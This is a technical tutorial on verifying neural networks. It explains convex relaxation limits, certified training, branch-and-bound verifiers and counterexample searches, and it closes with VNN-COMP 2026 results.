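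A small network in the paper by Athavale and colleagues shows how one unstable ReLU adds slack. Its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU needs no approximation. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so its ReLU has to be approximated. The resulting zonotope bounds the output between 0 and 3, although the output never exceeds 2.

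### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex shape around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The upper line bounds the triangle from above, and the conditions that the ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least z bound it from below. CROWN has to choose one lower line for each ReLU, but a linear program can use both lower conditions at once and find the lowest network output that all the triangles allow.

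For the example network, the linear program also gives −0.2. It reaches this value at x = 0 with p = 0 and q = 0.25, although the true value of q there is 0. Every convex shape that contains all the true values of q also contains this point. So no method that encloses p and q separately in convex shapes can certify the network.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They proved it applies to a large family of methods, including several that look quite different because they solve the problem's mathematical dual. To measure its effect in practice, they solved a linear program for every hidden neuron as well as for the output, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines.

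One of their experiments measured *robust error* on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted change. Counterexamples give a lower bound on it, and certificates give an upper bound. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel. Adversarial training means training on counterexamples found by an attack, and certified training is explained below.

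| Training | ε | Shown to fail | Not certified by an exact solver within an hour | Not certified by the tightest single-neuron relaxation | Not certified by a fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network with adversarial training, between 65.63 and 83.75 percent of the images were safe, but the tightest single-neuron relaxation certified only 38.41 percent. So it returned "unknown" for between 41 and 54 percent of the safe images. The same calculation gives 15 to 18 percent for the ordinary network and about 3 percent for the network with certified training. These networks are small, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones.

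Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest change that each method could certify as harmless. On ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest certified change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change an attack found. The true limit lies between the two, so part of the gap may be due to the attack missing smaller harmful changes.

Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN can give better bounds than a linear program. This is consistent with the barrier, because the linear programs in their comparison take the limits on hidden neurons from a method that takes less computation and leave them fixed, whereas α-CROWN improves those limits as it tunes the slopes. Salman and colleagues used linear programs to tighten the hidden limits too, and α-CROWN cannot beat that version because its two lines always enclose the whole triangle.

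### Relaxing several neurons together

The example network is easy to certify when p and q are considered together. For every x between −1 and 1, q is at most half of p. Adding this condition gives y = 0.3 + p − 2q ≥ 0.3, which is the exact minimum. A triangle around a single ReLU cannot express this condition because the condition involves both p and q.

*Multi-neuron relaxations* search for conditions of this kind automatically. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a network that finds the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 by computing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that relates the ReLU's output to both x₁ and x₂ gives the correct value, 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues,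 2023) proves that single-neuron relaxations, such as the triangle, cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. Inexact bounds can still be enough for a certificate, as 1.5 would be if the specification only required the output to stay below 2.

Multi-neuron relaxations take more computation, and Mao and colleagues prove that they are still incomplete. Their example is a network whose first layer produces two numbers, u₁ and u₂. The pair can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for any pair the first layer can produce. Any convex shape containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Even the best relaxation that works one layer at a time therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes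 the error arbitrarily large.

A relaxation can also cover several layers at once, but the problem remains unless it covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting extra layers that pass u₁ and u₂ along unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together includes both halves of the calculation. Computing the tightest convex shape for the whole network would give exact bounds, but is as hard as solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues have checked all their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

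The theorem shows that every such relaxation fails badly on some network, but not how often trained networks cause such failures. A verifier can also divide the inputs into smaller regions and bound each one separately. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more regions than a single-neuron one.

### What a negative bound means

Every lower bound produced by these methods has the same two components:

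lower bound = true minimum − slack.

For the example network, interval propagation gives 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 and α-CROWN gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The network is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the method. A user who sees only one of these bounds cannot tell how much of it comes from the network and how much from the method. Xu and colleagues write that "no conclusion can be drawn" when the bound is negative.

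The size of a negative bound can be just as misleading, because a safe network can have a more negative bound than an unsafe one. Replacing 0.3 with −0.1 in the example makes the network unsafe, and α-CROWN's bound is then −0.6. Keeping 0.3 but tripling the other two terms gives y = 0.3 + 3p − 6q, which is safe because its minimum is still 0.3, yet its bound is −1.2.

An "unknown" result can still change the estimated chance of a violation if we know how often the verifier certifies safe cases. In the earlier example with 1,000 specifications, an "unknown" raised that chance from 10 to 25 percent, but only because the verifier had certified most of the safe cases.

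A negative bound still has direct uses. The bound of −0.2 proves that y never falls below −0.2, which would be enough for a less demanding specification. The calculation also gives an input to test as a possible counterexample. With a slope of 1, the linear formula for the example is lowest at x = −1. The network outputs 0.3 there, so this input is not a counterexample.

### Certified training

The slack depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. The example network can be rewritten as

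y = 0.3 + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

This version gives the same output for every x from −1 to 1. Interval propagation bounds the two inner ReLUs to the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1.5, so the input to the outer ReLU ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. Its output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, and y lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which are its true limits. Interval propagation, the simplest method in this section, thus certifies the rewritten network, although α-CROWN could not certify the original.

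*Certified training* adjusts the weights so that a cheap method gives tight bounds. Gowal and colleagues run interval propagation during training and use it to build a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct label has its lowest possible score and every other label has its highest. They then minimise

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

The loss measures how badly the network classifies an image. The second term is large if the network is easy to fool or if its intervals are loose, so training favours weights that avoid both problems. Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually reduce κ to one half and raise ε to its target. They found training unstable without a gradual schedule.

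Earlier researchers had mostly tried to improve certified training by using tighter relaxations. Gowal and colleagues got better results with the loosest one, which required little enough computation to allow larger networks and more experiments. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they cut the share of test images without a certificate from 19.32 to 8.05 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they cut it from 78.22 to 67.96 percent for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They also trained a network on reduced versions of the ImageNet photographs, but 93.87 percent of the test images had no certificate even for changes of 1/255.

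Certified training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Salman and colleagues trained small networks in this way, using a different relaxation. The network trained for ε = 0.1 misclassified 4.09 percent of unaltered MNIST digits, and the one trained for ε = 0.3 misclassified 39.22 percent. The second network would be of little use even if its certificates were reliable. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might work better because networks can then represent more functions with exact bounds, but they leave this for future work.

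### What a certified score measures

Papers often summarise robustness as a certified score, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the network is weak, because the score also depends on the verifier. In an experiment by Salman and colleagues, one adversarially trained network scored 29 percent with the fast dual method, 38 percent with the tightest single-neuron relaxation and 66 percent with the exact solver. Its true score could have been as high as 84 percent, since the solver had found failures for only 16 percent of the images.

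Comparisons between networks can be even more misleading when one of them was trained to suit the verifier. At ε = 0.1, the network with certified training leads the one with adversarial training by 53 percentage points under the fast dual method. The exact solver shows that the true lead is between 2 and 20 points, so most of the apparent lead came from the certified-training network being easier to certify.

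Gowal and colleagues found that verified error "varies greatly with the verification method", and that training with one method can make a network easy to verify with that method only. They therefore ran an exact solver on every test image for up to ten minutes, tried a linear program if time ran out, and counted any remaining image as a failure. This makes the comparison fairer, but it will still overstate the error of a network that takes the solver longer to check.

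## Branch and bound: splitting the cases left unknown

When a bound is too loose to prove a network safe, a verifier can divide the problem into parts and bound each one. The ranges in each part are narrower, so the relaxation usually has less slack. *Branch and bound* keeps splitting until it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 combined branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors, as the best tools did the year before.

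### The algorithm

The search starts with the whole specification as its only open problem and repeats these steps:

1. Take an open problem and calculate a lower bound on its safety score. If the bound is positive, mark the problem as proved.
2. If the bound is not positive, run the network on the input where the relaxed formula is lowest. If the network violates the specification there, stop and return "unsafe".
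3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and add both parts to the open problems.
4. Return "safe" when no open problems remain, or "unknown" if time runs out first.

A verifier can split the range of an input, for example by halving it. It can also split an unstable ReLU into the case where the ReLU passes its value through and the case where it outputs zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer adds slack.

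Splitting input ranges works well for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split ReLUs instead. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

The method is sound because the parts together cover every input in the specification and each part has a sound bound. For ReLU networks it can also be complete, because the network is linear in each part once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU. Splitting n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ parts, so the search will finish but may take far too long.

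Bunel and colleagues point out that branch and bound also works for other kinds of network if there is a suitable way to bound them. When a network uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, splitting reduces the slack but does not remove it.

### Finishing the example

The example network from the previous section computes y = 0.3 + p − 2q, where p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of y is 0.3, but α-CROWN could only prove that y is at least −0.2.

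Suppose the verifier splits the ReLU that computes p. The input to that ReLU is x, so splitting it is the same as splitting the input range at x = 0.

In the left half, x lies between −1 and 0, so p is 0. The input to the other ReLU, x − 0.5, now lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so q is also 0 and y is exactly 0.3.

In the right half, x lies between 0 and 1, so p = x. The range of x − 0.5 is now −0.5 to 0.5. The ReLU for q is still unstable, but the upper line around it becomes 0.5x instead of 0.25(x + 1). This gives

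y ≥ 0.3 + x − 2 × 0.5x = 0.3.

Both halves have a lower bound of 0.3, so the network is safe.

The proof depends on recalculating the range of x − 0.5 after the split. If the verifier keeps the old range of −1.5 to 0.5, it also keeps the old upper line, and the bound in the right half is

y ≥ 0.3 + x − 2 × 0.25(x + 1) = −0.2 + 0.5x.

This is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.2. The left half also stays at −0.2, so this split alone doesn't improve the bound, and the verifier has to split the other ReLU as well.

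Recalculating ranges takes time, especially in deep networks, where one split can affect many later neurons. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calculates the ranges only once, before any splits, using α-CROWN. Each part then takes less time to bound, but the search may need more parts.

The choice of which ReLU to split also matters. Splitting the ReLU for q first would have proved the example safe without recalculating anything. If that ReLU is off, y = 0.3 + p, which is at least 0.3. If it is on, y = 1.3 + p − 2x. Since p is at least x, y is at least 1.3 − x, which is never below 0.3.

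Trying every possible split on a large network would take too long, so a verifier estimates which one will help most. Two rules for doing this are BaBSR and FSB. BaBSR makes a quick estimate for each ReLU. FSB takes the few ReLUs that BaBSR ranks highest, calculates bounds for each of those splits and picks the best. *Beta-CROWN* compares the two on a small CIFAR-10 network. Using FSB instead of BaBSR cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

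### How β-CROWN uses the splits

In the example, splitting a ReLU narrowed the range of x. Splitting a ReLU deep inside a network instead puts a condition on a hidden value, which CROWN's backward pass can't use. The pass ends with a linear formula in the inputs and finds the formula's lowest value over the whole input set, including inputs that don't meet the condition.

In the example, this makes the bound worse than it was before the split if the verifier still lets x range from −1 to 1. In the right half, the formula with the old line for q is −0.2 + 0.5x. Its lowest value over the full range is −0.7, at x = −1, which is not in the right half.

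β-CROWN corrects this by adding a term for each split. In the right half x is at least 0, so −βx is never positive there if β is at least 0. Adding it can only lower the formula, so the result is still a valid lower bound for that half:

y ≥ −0.2 + (0.5 − β)x.

Over the full range this gives −0.2 − |0.5 − β|, which reaches its highest value, −0.2, at β = 0.5. The verifier would get the same bound by restricting x directly. The same method gives a better range for the other ReLU. Subtracting βx from x − 0.5 and setting β to 1 shows that x − 0.5 is at least −0.5 in the right half. With this range, the final bound rises to 0.3.

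For a split ReLU with input z, β-CROWN subtracts βz in the part where z is at least 0 and adds βz in the part where z is negative. It does this at each layer of the backward pass, then adjusts the β values together with the slopes α to raise the bound. The bound is sound even if this adjustment stops early. *Beta-CROWN* proves that, if the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits. Improving those ranges as well can give a better bound.

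The extra terms also reveal combinations of splits that are impossible. In the example, p cannot be off while q is on, because x would have to be both below 0 and at least 0.5. If the verifier ignores these conditions, it gets y = 1.3 − 2x, with a lowest value of −0.7, and has no ReLUs left to split. This is why CROWN with splitting is not complete by itself. β-CROWN adds a term for each condition:

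1.3 − 2x + β₁x − β₂(x − 0.5).

Setting β₁ to 2 + β₂ cancels x and leaves a lower bound of 1.3 + 0.5β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ increases. This shows that no input belongs to this part, so the verifier can discard it.

β-CROWN made branch and bound much faster. On the same CIFAR-10 network, an older version based on linear programs handled an average of about 1,000 branches in 2,368 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN with FSB handled about 1,760 branches per second. Some of the difference comes from running on a graphics processor. With a limit of one hour for each of 100 problems, the older method ran out of time on 36 and β-CROWN on 3. *Fast and Complete*, which used bound propagation without the β terms, ran out of time on 17.

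### Cutting planes

Another way to tighten the bound is to add a *cutting plane*, an extra linear condition that excludes part of the relaxation but nothing the network can actually do. The previous section used one for the example network: q is never more than half of p. A verifier can use this condition in the same way as a split, by giving it a multiplier m of at least 0:

y ≥ 0.3 + p − 2q + m(q − p/2).

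The added term is never positive, so the bound is valid. Setting m to 2 cancels p and q and leaves 0.3, which proves the network safe without splitting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended bound propagation to handle cutting planes, which are conditions that can link neurons in any layers and variables that record whether each ReLU is on or off (*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*). They had noticed that a general-purpose integer programming solver could quickly settle some problems on which specialised verifiers ran out of time, occasionally without splitting. Their program, GCP-CROWN, therefore takes cutting planes from such a solver, which runs on ordinary processors with its own splitting switched off, while branch and bound runs on a graphics processor. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the standard oval20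 set, taking less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 set, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

A verifier can also obtain cutting planes from its own search, as the BICCOS algorithm does in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). Suppose the verifier has proved the part in which ReLUs 1 and 2 are on and ReLU 3 is off. No counterexample can have this pattern. If zᵢ is 1 when ReLU i is on and 0 when it is off, every counterexample must satisfy

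z₁ + z₂ + (1 − z₃) ≤ 2.

BICCOS first tries to strengthen the condition. For example, if the proof still works without fixing ReLU 3, the condition becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, which excludes more. It then adds the condition to all open problems. Unlike the condition on p and q, this condition can exclude inputs that the network may receive, but the verifier has already proved those inputs safe.

Tighter relaxations are especially useful on large networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that each split helps less when a network has many unstable ReLUs, because most of the slack remains. Its method therefore adds conditions linking several neurons, which tightens the bounds in every part.

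### Attack, bound, then branch

Many verifiers try quicker methods before they start splitting:

1. An attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, there is no need to calculate any bounds.
2. An incomplete method such as α-CROWN tries to prove the whole specification at once.
3. Branch and bound takes over if neither succeeds.

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, has only the attack and the incomplete bound, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN helps to show what splitting adds. On a difficult set of 60 problems, described below, each found 11 violations, but SuperSimple proved none of the specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

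Verifiers often keep searching for counterexamples during branch and bound. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the network on the inputs where the relaxed bound is lowest, as in the algorithm above. The one in *IBP Regularization* repeats, with various settings, a gradient attack that follows the slope of the safety score.

A branch-and-bound verifier has a lower and an upper limit on the true minimum throughout the search. The lower limit is the lowest bound for any part, and the upper limit is the lowest score the network has produced on any tested input. In the example, the lower limit before the split is −0.2 and the upper limit is 0.3, the network's score at x = 0. After the split, both limits are 0.3.

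If time runs out, the verifier can still report both limits, which are more informative than a bare "unknown".

Applying the same approach to a set of test images gives a range for the share that are safe. *Beta-CROWN* reports results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images. CROWN alone certified 15.8 percent of them. Branch and bound, stopped early, certified 72.7 percent in an average of seven seconds per image. A gradient attack failed on 73.2 percent, so the true share was between 72.7 and 73.2 percent. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tested on 200 images, the limits were 46.5 and 65.0 percent, which left 18.5 percent of the images undecided.

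### Using the tree to find counterexamples

The splits form a tree, with the original problem at the root and two branches at each split. To prove a network safe, the verifier has to rule out counterexamples in every branch, so the order in which it searches them makes little difference. If the network is unsafe, a single counterexample ends the search, so searching the right branch first can save a lot of time.

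Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use this idea in a verifier called Oliva. It gives each undecided part a score:

λ × (number of splits so far ÷ number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ) × (the part's bound ÷ the most negative bound).

The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A part scores higher if its bound is very negative, and also if the bound is still negative after many splits, because slack is then less likely to be the reason. One version of Oliva always follows the branch with the highest score. Another sometimes chooses at random, mostly early in the search, in case the scores are misleading. As the previous section showed, a safe part can have a very negative bound, so Oliva may follow the wrong branch. This only slows the search, because Oliva keeps the other branches and can still prove the network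 safe.

The experiments covered 690 problems on five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ordinary branch and bound, which took the parts in the order they arose, solved 276. The version of Oliva that always follows the highest score solved 539 with the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing ReLUs. Its median speedup per problem was about 2.2 times and its largest about 81, but in the worst case it took roughly 50 times as long. Several of the largest speedups came on problems where the ordinary search ran close to the time limit. The gains came from unsafe networks, and Oliva took about as long as the ordinary search on safe ones.

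In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN solved only 307 problems. That comparison is less informative because α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor, and the paper describes a machine with eight processor cores and doesn't mention one.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which uses the tree only to look for counterexamples. Most attacks search the space of inputs, but BaB-Attack searches combinations of on and off ReLUs. Its beam search keeps a limited number of promising branches at each level and drops the rest. It also collects inputs from quicker attacks and searches ReLU patterns similar to the ones those inputs produce. BaB-Attack is a falsifier because it drops branches without proving them safe.

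BaB-Attack was tested on problems that no verifier could prove and on which strong attacks had failed. According to Huan Zhang's slides on the method, those attacks were a gradient attack with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. BaB-Attack found counterexamples to some of these problems, which were therefore unsafe. Anyone who had taken the failure of both the verifiers and the earlier attacks as good evidence of safety would have been wrong about them. BaB-Attack also succeeded more often, and with less computation, than attacks based on a general integer programming solver.

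### When time runs out

For some specifications, even unlimited splitting may not settle the question. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that compare two runs of a network, such as a rule that similar inputs must produce similar outputs. Its verifier, SABRE, splits on whether a ReLU's input is larger in one run or the other. Suppose the input is larger by d in the first run. The ReLU's output in that run can then exceed its output in the second by anything from 0 to d, so the split doesn't determine the exact difference. SABRE solved more problems than methods that split individual ReLUs, but it is still incomplete.

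For ordinary specifications on ReLU networks, the obstacle is time. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems called Challenging Certified Training, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built from six image classifiers. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a type of convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, which is the score the network would have if every undecided image were safe.

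| Network | Images and largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
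| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 4.99 percent. At 1,000 seconds each, those tasks took almost 35 days of computing. All six networks had gone through certified training, which makes networks easier to verify, so the timeout rate would probably be higher for networks trained in other ways.

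For the competition, Kaulen chose ten problems from each network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems (63 percent), with an average time limit of six minutes. This rate is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary test images, because Kaulen deliberately favoured hard cases.

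A longer time limit may not help much. In the *Beta-CROWN* experiments, the verifier solved more than 90 percent of the problems within ten seconds, but 3 percent of the problems on one network were still undecided after an hour. A complete verifier with a time limit is therefore incomplete in practice. The cases it leaves unknown depend on the computer and the time limit as well as the network.

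Those unknowns can also change which network appears safer. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost 6 percentage points higher than the wide one's, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. If all of the wide network's undecided images are safe and all of the ordinary network's are unsafe, the wide network is ahead by more than 8 points.

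## Counterexample search: what a hit and a miss show

A single run can confirm a counterexample, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Its value as evidence depends on how the search works and what kind of violation it would have had to find.

### Following the slope

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on neural networks. It starts from a random input in the permitted set C and calculates how the safety score would change if each input value rose slightly. It then moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score. If a value leaves C, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. It repeats this process until the score reaches zero or less or it hits a set limit, and can then restart from another random input.

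The toy network from the first section outputs −|x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between −2 and 2. Under the tighter requirement that the output stay above −3.9, it fails only in two small corners of the square. Suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.3) with a step of 0.5. Raising either input lowers the output, so PGD moves to (1, 0.8), then (1.5, 1.3), then (2, 1.8), where the safety score is 0.1. The next step lands outside the square at (2.5, 2.3), and the projection brings it back to (2, 2). The output there is −4 and the score is −0.1, so PGD finds a counterexample in four steps.

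PGD works well here because following the slope leads to a violation from almost any starting point. For many networks, though, the score has several valleys, and PGD usually ends up at the bottom of the one it started in. If the score there is still positive, the attack fails, even if another valley goes below zero. Restarting from new points helps only if one of them is in a valley that goes below zero.

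### Searching without the slope

A black-box search uses only the system's inputs and outputs. It suits systems whose weights are secret or that include ordinary code with no useful gradient. The simplest version tries random inputs, but these tend to cluster and leave gaps.

*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a tool that spreads its points more evenly by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into n equal slices and puts exactly one of the n points in each slice. The tool uses these samples to estimate where the network's outputs are highest and lowest, then improves the estimates with L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that searches only within the input limits.

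Das's later tool, SobolBox, took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It samples inputs using Sobol sequences, which fill the space evenly as points are added. It first checks whether any sample is already a counterexample. If none is, it starts from the samples with the most extreme outputs and runs L-BFGS-B together with a particle swarm, a group of candidate points that move towards the best results found so far. Finally, it searches around each extreme for violations.

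The premise is that violations are most likely near the extremes of the outputs. This is certainly true if the requirement concerns a single output, such as y > 0, because the lowest value of y violates the requirement if any value does. The premise is less reliable when the requirement compares two outputs. The input that gives one label its highest score may give the correct label an even higher score, while the violation is at an input with less extreme scores.

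### Searching along a simulated path

Control systems are harder to search because the controller acts repeatedly. Sasaki contrasts the open-loop specifications in VNN-COMP, which deal with a network on its own, with closed-loop problems, in which the network is part of a moving system. Each action changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input, so a series of actions that each look harmless can end in a crash.

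*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for falsifiers of such systems. The problems include a car's automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and a system that stops an F-16 aircraft from hitting the ground. A falsifier has to find starting conditions or an input signal, such as the throttle position over time, that makes a simulation violate a requirement.

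Most of these tools calculate a safety margin for each simulated run and try to reduce it. One requirement for the gearbox is that the car's speed v stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The margin is

the smallest value of 120 − v(t), for t from 0 to 20.

If the speed must stay below 120 and peaks at 112, the margin is 8. The falsifier changes the throttle and brake signals, runs the simulation again and favours changes that reduce the margin. A margin of zero or less is a violation.

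The margin can be a poor guide when a requirement has several parts. Another gearbox requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. By the usual definition, the margin is the larger of two amounts: how far the engine's peak is above 3,000, and how far the car's peak speed is below 35. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 34. The margin is then 500, although the car is only 1 below its limit. Small changes to the car's speed don't affect the margin until the engine's peak falls almost to 3,000.

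Some entrants add extra guidance to the search. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote an additional score for each requirement by hand. For the speed limit of 120, this score rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking in the first 25. CRLFal instead trains a network to choose inputs and rewards it for each step that contributes to a violation. ATheNA may use up to 1,500 search steps, and CRLFal up to 100 simulations. ATheNA's success also depends on what its team learned about the models, so an engineer who runs it on an unfamiliar system with only the automatic margin should expect a lower detection rate.

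A falsifier also has to reduce a continuous signal to a manageable list of numbers. In a problem with five cars following one another, one version of the rules lets the throttle and brake change every 5 seconds over 100 seconds, so the falsifier has 40 numbers to choose. If the cars collide only when the first driver brakes twice within three seconds, no search under those rules can find the failure.

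Some simulations take hours, so the tool ARIsTEO builds a faster, approximate model and searches that for failures instead. When it finds one, it runs the same input on the original model, because only a failure there is a counterexample. If the original model does not fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. Khandait also checked whether the input signals that competitors submitted violated the requirements.

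### A violation that is easy to miss

A small network shows how badly these searches can fail. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and computes

y = 0.3 − (0.5/w) × [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

The output y is 0.3 except within a distance w of the point c, where it has a dip shaped like an upside-down tent. At c, y is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The specification requires y to be positive, so the network is unsafe.

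The output is zero or less only within 0.4w of c. If w is 0.00001, the violating inputs form an interval 0.000008 long, which is 4 millionths of the range. A search through 100,000 random points misses it with probability

(1 − 0.000004)^100,000 ≈ 0.67.

A 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 750,000 points.

Spacing the points evenly helps a little. With 100,000 points, the gaps are 0.00002 wide, and the search misses a randomly placed dip about 60 percent of the time. With 250,000 points it always finds the dip, but choosing that number requires knowing the dip's width in advance. The same spacing for ten inputs would take about 10⁵⁴ points.

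PGD does no better. The slope is zero everywhere outside the dip, so a search that starts there never moves. Only one random start in 100,000 lands inside the dip, so an attack with 500 restarts fails about 99.5 percent of the time, whether it takes ten steps from each start or ten thousand. Even a start inside the dip may not help, because a step of 0.01 overshoots it by a wide margin.

Anyone who reads the weights can find the violation with five evaluations. The formula changes slope only at c − w, c and c + w, so its lowest value, −0.2, must be at one of those points or at an end of the range.

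Flat regions also occur in networks built for practical tasks. One VNN-COMP problem set uses traffic-sign classifiers that contain sign functions, which output only −1 or 1. A sign function has zero slope everywhere except at its jump, so an attack needs another way to choose a direction, such as calculating slopes from a smooth curve that replaces the sign function. Ladner and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 problems, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. No other tool solved any, although some may have failed for reasons other than the flat regions, such as not supporting this type of network.

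### An attack and a verifier on the same problems

VNN-COMP 2026 had thirteen entrants and 3,373 problems on its main track. It kept the scoring described in the first section, with 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one. Tools still had to prove any violation they claimed, but they could claim "safe" without evidence. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from the tools as a longer-term goal.

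The organisers scored each tool on each problem set as a percentage of the best tool's points on that set, and counted negative totals as zero. Every set had equal weight, so one of the 12 problems in the smallest set counted as much as 90 problems in safeNLP, the largest.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It uses a PGD attack and incomplete bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, but no splitting. The table compares it with the winner, α,β-CROWN, on every main-track set in which SuperSimple solved at least one problem. SuperSimple's number comes first in each pair.

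| Problem set | Subject | Violations found | Safe cases proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentences sent to chatbots | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| CORA | Small image classifiers | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 categories | 35 / 38 | 0 / 139 |
| SAT ReLU | Logic puzzles written as networks | 34 / 50 | 31 / 50 |
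| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 categories | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| MalBeWare | Malware detection | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| ReluSplitter | Networks rewritten to be hard to verify | 24 / 24 | 28 / 96 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Image classifiers | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
| Dist Shift | Slanted handwritten digits | 8 / 8 | 53 / 64 |
| Cersyve | Safety of control systems | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 1 / 1 | 14 / 59 |
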